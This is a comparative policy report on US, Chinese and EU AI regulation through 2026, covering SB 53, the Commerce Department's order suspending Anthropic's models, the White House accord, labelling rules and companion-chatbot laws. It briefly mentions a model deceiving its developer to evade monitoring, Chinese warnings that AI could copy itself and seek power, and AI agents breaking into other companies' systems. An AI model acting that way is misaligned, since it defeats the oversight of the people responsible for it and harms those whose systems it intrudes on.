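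- **Transparency report.** Every covered developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.
- **Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the emergency office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
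- **Whistleblower protection.** A developer may not punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Developers could previously abandon their safety promises without legal consequences, but in California a large developer can no longer do so quietly. The state cannot block a release, and it does not judge the quality of the frameworks, so a company can comply by following a weak one. Publishing the frameworks may help, since researchers and rivals can compare them and embarrass the company with the worst one.

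The definition of a critical safety incident has a large gap because it covers theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A company need not report that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model if nobody is hurt. The definition does cover a model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, as long as the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose work concerns these safety risks, and other staff must rely on the state's general law.

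The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that Wiener dropped the shutdown capability, the duties that applied before training, the yearly outside audit and the much larger fines from the vetoed bill. He also dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom had justified his veto mainly by objecting to a threshold based on a model's size, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold. That suggests that he, or the companies lobbying him, objected more to the duties than to the threshold.

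Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement as already complying with the state's rules. The final law allows something similar only for federal incident-reporting standards. SB 53 meets the narrow definition of the market story because the company still decides whether to release a model, but the legislature would not have written the law if it simply trusted companies.

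### The December order

On 11 December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He objected to 50 sets of state rules and singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force models to give false answers. In July, *America's AI Action Plan* had still recommended that Washington leave "prudent" state laws alone.

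An executive order cannot cancel a state law. A federal statute can, and so can a regulation that an agency issues under a statute, while a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Trump could only direct federal officials to use the powers they already had:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
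2. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
3. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws.
4. The FTC had to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving customers.
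5. Two White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress.

Every step except drafting a bill had a legal weakness. The task force could argue that a state was interfering with interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The communications commission regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, and its power over AI models is doubtful. An FTC policy statement doesn't have the force of law. States could argue that Congress had never approved the new conditions on the broadband money.

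The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI only from the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over any of them.

The order could still deter states from regulating. A state that expected to win in court might prefer not to pay for the case or risk its broadband funds, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, later in the month the order was issued.

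### Beijing makes everyone label

In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory technical standard. The 2022 rules on deep synthesis had already required labels, but mainly from the companies that supplied the tools, and a label could disappear when someone copied a file from one app to another. The new measures therefore give duties to everyone who handles the content.

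The company whose tool makes the content must add two kinds of label. The first is visible or audible and, as under the 2022 rules, is compulsory for anything that could mislead people. Under the standard, the height of lettering on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shorter side, and a label on a video must last at least two seconds. An audio file may carry a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code. The second label is hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and identifies the content as AI-generated and the company that made it.

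The platform where someone posts the file must then check the metadata and tell viewers one of three things:

- If the hidden label is there, the content is AI-generated.
- If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, it may be AI-generated.
- If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it is suspected to be AI-generated.

Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. They may ask a company for a version without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months. App stores must check whether an app generates content and, if so, whether arrangements are in place to label it. Nobody may remove or forge labels, or supply tools for doing so. WeChat, Douyin and other large platforms had introduced labels or ways to declare AI content by the time the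 rules took effect.

The measures are binding, but they set no fines of their own and leave officials to apply existing laws. They lean towards protection, because viewers learn that something is fake and can still watch it. The hidden label also helps the police trace a video to the tool that made it, and the records can help them find whoever asked for an unlabelled copy, which is very useful to a state that verifies every user's identity.

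The EU and California had written comparable duties but had not yet applied them, so the slogan that Europe regulates while others innovate is wrong on this subject too. The AI Act's requirement for machine-readable marks was due to apply in August 2026, and California's rules for platforms that host generators begin in 2027.

### A statute and two kinds of guidance

On 28 October the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, while improving ethical norms, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision. This put AI into one of China's main internet statutes, which outranks any rule the CAC can issue. But the article gives companies no duties and sets no deadlines for officials. The legislature passed this general article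 instead of the comprehensive AI law, which had dropped out of the legislative plan. Other amendments raised the maximum fines for security failures and for leaving banned content online to 10 million yuan, for AI companies as for other network operators.

On 15 September, bodies working under the CAC's guidance published the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding recommendations that covers catastrophic risks. The framework did not rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities, after which a system might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The first edition, from 2024, contained a similar warning. The second made preventing loss of control a guiding principle, and recommended that people keep the final say at critical points and be able to cut off a system in an emergency. It also covered the risk that models help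 non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

This framework is good evidence that officials and experts close to China's main AI regulator take loss of control seriously enough to publish on it, which would not be expected if China regulated AI only to censor it. But it doesn't show that Chinese companies must do anything about the danger, since a developer that ignores the advice breaks no rule.

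Voluntary standards in China are not always optional in practice, however. The national standard on the security of generative AI, which took effect on 1 November, is formally a recommendation. But it covers the same kinds of tests that regulators use when deciding whether to accept a chatbot's filing, so a company that offers a chatbot to the public in effect has to follow it. The advice on loss of control was not tied to an approval process.

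### Brussels applies one chapter and proposes to delay another

On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission published a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. Without such help, a rejected job applicant might have to prove how a confidential algorithm reached its decision.

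The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement among the governments and the Parliament. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was handling the directive there, protested that only the large technology companies would benefit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied giving in to American pressure and said the aim was to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. The timing is weak evidence of American pressure, since a work programme takes months to prepare. A separate EU law on defective products extends strict liability to software from December 2026, but it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, not discrimination.

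In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 10 July the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. The act's duties on these models began on schedule on 2 August, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until August 2026.

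The safety chapter, for the most capable models, is close enough to SB 53 and the Chinese framework to allow a comparison.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter | China's framework, second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Statute, up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Guidance, no penalties |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ | AI in general |
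| Loss of control | One form of catastrophic risk, which large developers must assess | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | A possible future danger, with advice on prevention |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No deadline |
| Stolen weights | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable within 5 days | No reporting duty |

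On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the act's duties for high-risk AI beyond August 2026. They would start once technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal, one of two in a package called the Digital Omnibus, needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments, which adopted a delay in 2026.

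The Commission proposed the delay mainly for practical reasons. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and companies were waiting for European standards to define these requirements in engineering terms. The standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and many countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without a delay, small companies would have faced large fines under requirements that were not yet fully defined.

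This argument justifies the delay but not the rest of the package. The Commission also proposed to stop requiring registration of systems that have sensitive uses but that their makers judge not to be high-risk, and to remove companies' duty to train their staff in AI. The package's second proposal would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data and made it easier to train models on such data. It would also have loosened Article 22, Europe's old rule on automated decisions, for decisions needed for a contract. None of these changes had anything to do with late standards, and competitiveness explains them better.

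Before the package appeared, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had called the plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They objected that people would go longer without protection from systems already in use, and that companies that had prepared on time would gain nothing from doing so. Supporters of the delay could reply that the prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models remained in force. The rights story predicted that the rules protecting job applicants and borrowers most directly would hold, but the EU proposed to postpone them while keeping its limits on the largest, mostly American models.

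### Three ways of invoking a rival

American officials often referred to China. When he announced the action plan, Trump argued that companies could not pay for every article they trained on because "China's not doing it" (Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*). That may well be true in practice, but China's 2023 measures require developers to respect intellectual property in training data. When Trump called for a single federal standard in November, he warned that China would otherwise easily catch up.

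His argument assumes that rules at home hold back American companies but not Chinese ones. By December 2025, Chinese companies had to get official acceptance before offering most chatbots to the public, file their algorithms and label their tools' output. No federal law imposed similar requirements on their American competitors. A narrower version of his argument holds, because American developers do face some limits on internal training and use that their Chinese rivals do not. China's binding rules mostly concern services offered to the public and leave a laboratory free to train and use a powerful model internally, whereas California's SB 53 partly covers that stage.

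Beijing seldom named the United States as its rival. Three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promotes international standards and help for poorer countries, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Just Security found that the Chinese plan avoids mentioning the United States or any other country, and that its overall tone does not favour deregulation. In his speech, Li warned that AI could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies, which most listeners would have taken as aimed at Washington. China is also competing, for the support of countries that fear dependence on American technology. Its labelling measures have no obvious connection with that competition, since they deal with fake content on Chinese platforms.

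The Commission compared Europe with both powers. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris that the AI race was far from over and that Europe could still lead. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness measured the EU against America and China, called in September for a pause in the high-risk rules. European officials, like American officials, feared falling behind, but they could not claim a lead to protect. The delay they proposed would have helped European employers and software companies that use AI, but done little for laboratories trying to build models that could compete with OpenAI's or DeepSeek's.

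## 2026: Washington halts two models, Brussels delays its law, Beijing regulates companion chatbots

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly removed duties from AI developers. On 12 June 2026 its Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic an order that led the company to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The department acted under export control law, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for testing new models. That summer the EU postponed much of the AI Act, and China's rules on chatbots that act as friends or partners took effect.

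### From a voluntary order to a compulsory letter

In an executive order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to design a framework for the strongest models. Under it, developers could give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose trusted partners to receive it first. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the order deliberately avoided licensing, which White House adviser David Sacks thought would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulators.

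Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused Pentagon terms allowing their use "for any lawful purpose" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts, and Anthropic went to court. It still kept working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models before release.

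On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block this work, and Mythos 5 has fewer.

Three days later a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

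### Two accounts of the danger

Officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might then use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

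Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only orally. It also said that the reported weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could already do what the weakness unlocked. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make safeguards perfect, so recalling every model with a flaw of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

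More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. An anonymous source close to the company, and so not a neutral one, told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But Anthropic had itself held an earlier Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

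Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the order was aimed at the company or was "extreme national-security hawkery". He also pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britons from the best American models.

Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model as well, and OpenAI agreed. If Axios's source is right that Anthropic also got a request first, the two companies were treated similarly until Anthropic declined. That weakens the punishment theory but doesn't rule it out, because the earlier quarrel may have made officials quicker to use force.

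### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick's letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

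Officials call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter and do not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chip equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter was new because it covered every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security.

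Mayer Brown identifies three legal difficulties:

- **The item.** The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. A rule from Biden's last days in office, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered model weights but not models.
- **The act.** A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, and the weights never move. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had said that remote use of software, without a transfer of the technology or code, is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have added remote access to its powers, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked them.
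- **The reach.** The military intelligence regulation concerns listed countries, but the letter applied to people from all countries.

The government's best argument was that the models were dangerous. Mayer Brown accepts that their reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, which is the concern the regulation is meant to address. That worry would support requiring a licence for users in China much more than for users in Canada.

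An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The department withdrew the order before the end of the month, so a court may never have to rule on that argument, and the department could then claim the same authority over another model.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

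Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional safeguard. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old ones, the case for the order looks weaker, but the public learned of that judgement from Anthropic, which benefits from it. The new safeguard also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

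Lutnick set conditions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

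Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter needs no such review. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, and said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

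Asked at the hearing whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the department was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. A voluntary system backed by a possible recall is close to compulsory for any company that sells worldwide.

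American developers were now in a position similar to that of Chinese chatbot companies in 2023, which could not read the standard in advance and had to learn in private talks what regulators would accept. Chinese officials had tested answers about politics, while American officials were worried about hacking.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The company called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". No one needed a licence this time, but the government still influenced who could use a commercial product. Some European legislators called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

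### The White House accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' computer systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

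In the one-page accord, the companies promised to build internal controls and hire independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to prevent their tools from being able to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

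Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the document made self-regulation Washington's official answer to the safety failures. It leaves room for later "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a schedule after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

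| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check than most such promises, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the schedule does not say when the auditors must finish, and each company hires its own. In 2023, seven companies also voluntarily promised President Biden that they would test their models before release. Biden's order turned part of that promise into a reporting duty. Trump revoked the order, then adopted a similar set of promises himself.

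The government's role has also drawn criticism. In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, saying Congress needed it while considering legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which by then had also been renamed after "super intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. If political staff can influence its tests, a developer that has quarrelled with the president has less reason to trust the results, and so do a favoured company's competitors when that company passes.

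### Chips, state laws and preemption

The United States also tightened its export controls on hardware. Chinese companies had been getting computing power from Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

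The rule applies to the chips, which the department has controlled since 2022, so it avoids much of the argument about remote access that the Anthropic letter raised. It is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision eleven months earlier to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Together, the two policies mean Washington may approve a sale to a Chinese company and still restrict that company's use of rented chips in another country.

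Congress passed no general law on frontier models, and the states kept writing their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California's SB 53 usually allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York had opened registration for developers by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

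Illinois went further in July with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had included yearly audits in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and left them out of SB 53. The White House had also asked companies to do something similar, but through a voluntary accord that signatories can abandon whenever they like, whereas Illinois can enforce its law.

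The federal government could still override these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a bill that would preempt them. The clearest result so far is the Justice Department's support for xAI's suit against Colorado, which replaced the challenged law before it took effect. In October Politico published a confidential bill, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that would also override some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said it would revise the wording.

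Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Overriding state AI laws now requires votes from Democrats, most of whom want a strong federal standard in exchange, and such a standard would need Trump's signature. By early December no federal statute had broadly displaced the state laws, so companies training frontier models had to prepare for laws in New York and Illinois as well as California.

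### Brussels sets later dates

The European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter, and the regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on high-risk systems would have begun.

| Duty | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
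| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for tools already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or seeing a deepfake | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

Parliament and the member governments rejected the Commission's idea of tying the start of the duties to when technical standards are ready, and chose fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but the same problem will return in late 2027 if the standards are late again.

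The delay's effects can last longer than sixteen months. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the start date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. The later start date gives companies more time to qualify for this exemption. An employer could buy hiring software in 2029 that is exempt because its maker launched it in 2027.

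Public authorities get longer for these older systems, until August 2030. The 2024 act already contained that date, although the law firm Cooley lists it among the new extensions.

The final text is stricter than the Commission's proposal in several places. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration duty for systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the governments kept a simpler version of it. Companies must still help their staff learn about AI, though no longer to any particular level. A company that wants to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check a system for bias must show that this is "strictly necessary", a tougher test than the Commission had proposed.

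The new regulation also adds two bans that the Commission had not proposed, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers nudifiers, AI tools that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

A company breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result of the design and the company has not taken reasonable safety measures. The second condition covers general image generators as well as apps that advertise the function. The American Take It Down Act deals with the same harm only once someone publishes an image.

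Most duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The new regulation also makes the office the sole supervisor of most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises and impose fines.

Europe thus delayed protection for job applicants and borrowers while strengthening its supervision of the largest model developers, most of which are American. The missing standards explain the delay for high-risk systems reasonably well. The rules for general-purpose models had a code of practice ready in time, and this difference in preparation fits the result at least as well as any ranking of European values.

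### Beijing looks at research and agents

China's 2026 ethics review measures partly fill a gap in the country's AI rules, which had mostly not covered laboratories' internal work. In its August 2025 draft, the industry ministry asked companies, universities and research institutes to have a committee review AI projects that raise ethical risks, normally within 30 days. Outside experts would then review the riskiest projects again.

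This duty applies at the research stage, and American federal law imposes no equivalent on private companies. The duty's weakness is that the first review takes place inside the organisation that wants the project to go ahead, and the ethical concerns include public order as well as safety and fairness.

Chinese authorities also issued a policy document on AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Policy documents in China set goals for ministries and local governments, but they do not usually bind companies until a regulator turns them into rules, as the CAC did with the Party's 2020 document on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

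### Companion chatbots in China, California and New York

A companion chatbot plays a friend, relative or romantic partner and remembers what its user has told it. In the United States, parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Two American states had binding rules on this harm before China did. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The CAC published draft measures on 27 December 2025, issued the final version on 10 April 2026 and brought it into force on 15 July.

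The final Chinese measures contain user thresholds, protections for minors and bans on certain content. The December draft shows how Beijing proposed to put these provisions into practice. It covered any AI service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people in China. The table compares the draft with the two state laws.

| | China, December 2025 draft | California, SB 243 | New York |
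|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is a machine | Prominent notice, repeated when a user seems too dependent | Required if a reasonable person could be misled | At the start and at least every three hours |
| Long sessions | Reminder to pause after two hours, for everyone | Reminder every three hours, for known minors | No separate rule |
| Talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services | The company must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services |
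| Minors | A special mode, guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and parental controls | Measures against sexual content | No special rules |
| Political content | Bans on content that harms national security or spreads rumours | None | None |
| Official review | Security assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | None before launch, but yearly reports from July 2027 | None |
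| Enforcement | Regulators | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

On paper, the draft offered more protection than either state law. It barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human relationships a design goal, and it required separate consent before they trained models on users' conversations with their companions. Companies below the user thresholds, such as one with 50,000 monthly users, would be exempt from the security assessment but would still have these duties.

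Some of these protections require a lot of surveillance. A company has to assess users' emotions continuously to notice that someone is dependent or desperate, and it needs to know whom to call. Where accounts are already tied to real identities, the police could also want these records. California avoids much of this surveillance by requiring only a protocol from companies and by applying its child rules to users the company knows are minors. But limiting the rules to known minors gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. The Chinese draft tried to solve that problem by having services detect likely minors and switch them to the protected mode.

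The ban on political content is control in this report's narrow sense and is unrelated to loneliness or suicide. The other rules mostly protect users from companies. They rest on much the same theory of harm as the American laws, which is that a product earning money from attention will encourage attachment, and that children and people in distress are least able to resist. Trump's December 2025 order exempted state child safety laws from the federal override it proposed.

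The largest remaining difference is who can act when a company ignores the rules. An injured Californian can sue the company even if no official acts. The Chinese measures leave enforcement to regulators, who can remove a service quickly but do not have to remove it when a parent asks. The EU has no law specific to companion chatbots. Since August its AI Act has required new chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and the Act's older ban on manipulative AI would cover a companion that pushed a user into serious harm.

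## Whether the stories predicted the record

In December 2025, China's CAC published draft rules on companion chatbots that would ban political content, as the control story predicts. The rules would also protect lonely users much as New York and California do. Scoring the story as simply right or wrong would misdescribe rules like these, so this report also allows a middle verdict.

### The score

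A hit means the main events went as the story predicted. A partial verdict means the prediction held for only some of a government's important rules, at only one level of government, or in only one of the two countries in the race story. A miss means events went against the prediction, and "no test" means nothing in the period settled the question. Each cell gives two verdicts, first for events before Bradford's book appeared in September 2023, then for events from then until December 2026. American state laws count toward the American verdicts.

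| Question | Markets (United States) | Control (China) | Rights (EU) | Race story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who binds companies first? | Partial, then partial | Partial, then partial | Partial, then hit | Miss, then miss |
| Whom do the first rules protect? | Partial, then miss | Partial, then partial | Hit, then hit | Partial, then partial |
| Will the state pull a commercial model off the market? | No test, then hit | Partial, then partial | Hit, then hit | No test, then miss |
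| Do rules tighten or loosen when competition sharpens? | No test, then partial | Hit, then partial | No test, then partial | Partial, then partial |
| Does the state bind itself? | Partial, then hit | Hit, then hit | Hit, then partial | Partial, then partial |

Of the twenty later verdicts, the ones that count as predictions, six are hits, eleven are partial and three are misses.

The rights story did best, matching three later events. One, the EU's adoption of the AI Act, is weak evidence because Bradford already expected it. The other two are better evidence. The first duties to apply under the act, in February 2025, were bans that protect individuals, such as the ban on reading employees' emotions. And Italy's data protection authority, which had forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. The story was less accurate about whether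 governments would restrict themselves, since the act leaves out armies and intelligence services.

Most of the control story's predictions were only partly right because the CAC tends to put control of speech and protection of users into the same regulation. The one later prediction it got right was that the Chinese state would exempt itself, but the race story also predicts this, so we can't tell which story explains the exemption.

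The market story was clearly wrong on one question, whom the rules protect. The main binding American rules since September 2023 protect people from companies or from each other. The Take It Down Act protects people shown in fake intimate images, and the companion laws protect users in distress. None of these rules protects a company from the government, though Trump attempted this with his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The record is mixed on who moves first. Congress has still passed no general AI law, but Biden's order required the developers of the largest models to report to Washington from early 2024, about a year and a half before the EU's duties on such models began. The story was clearly right on the last question, because the budget office restricted agencies' use of AI under both presidents.

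The race story did worst, with no hits. China kept adding rules for its own companies without waiting for the United States, and the US government forced a leading model off the market. The partial verdicts come mostly from American policy, such as the chip controls and the repeal of Biden's order. The story describes some American officials' thinking fairly well but China's actions poorly.

Europe was first to establish a right against automated decisions and to pass a comprehensive AI law, but China was first to regulate recommendation algorithms, chatbots and the labelling of AI content. The slogan that Europe regulates while others innovate is therefore only partly right about who regulates first.

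### Verdicts that depend on the scorer

The least secure verdict is the market story's hit on pulling a model. It depends on using Bradford's version of the story, which makes an exception for national security, and on believing the Commerce Department's statement that its June 2026 letter to Anthropic was about foreign military intelligence. Under the plain version, without that exception, the event is a miss, and the market story's later record falls from two hits and one miss to one hit and two misses. If security was only a pretext and the administration was really punishing a company it had quarrelled with, Bradford's version missed too.

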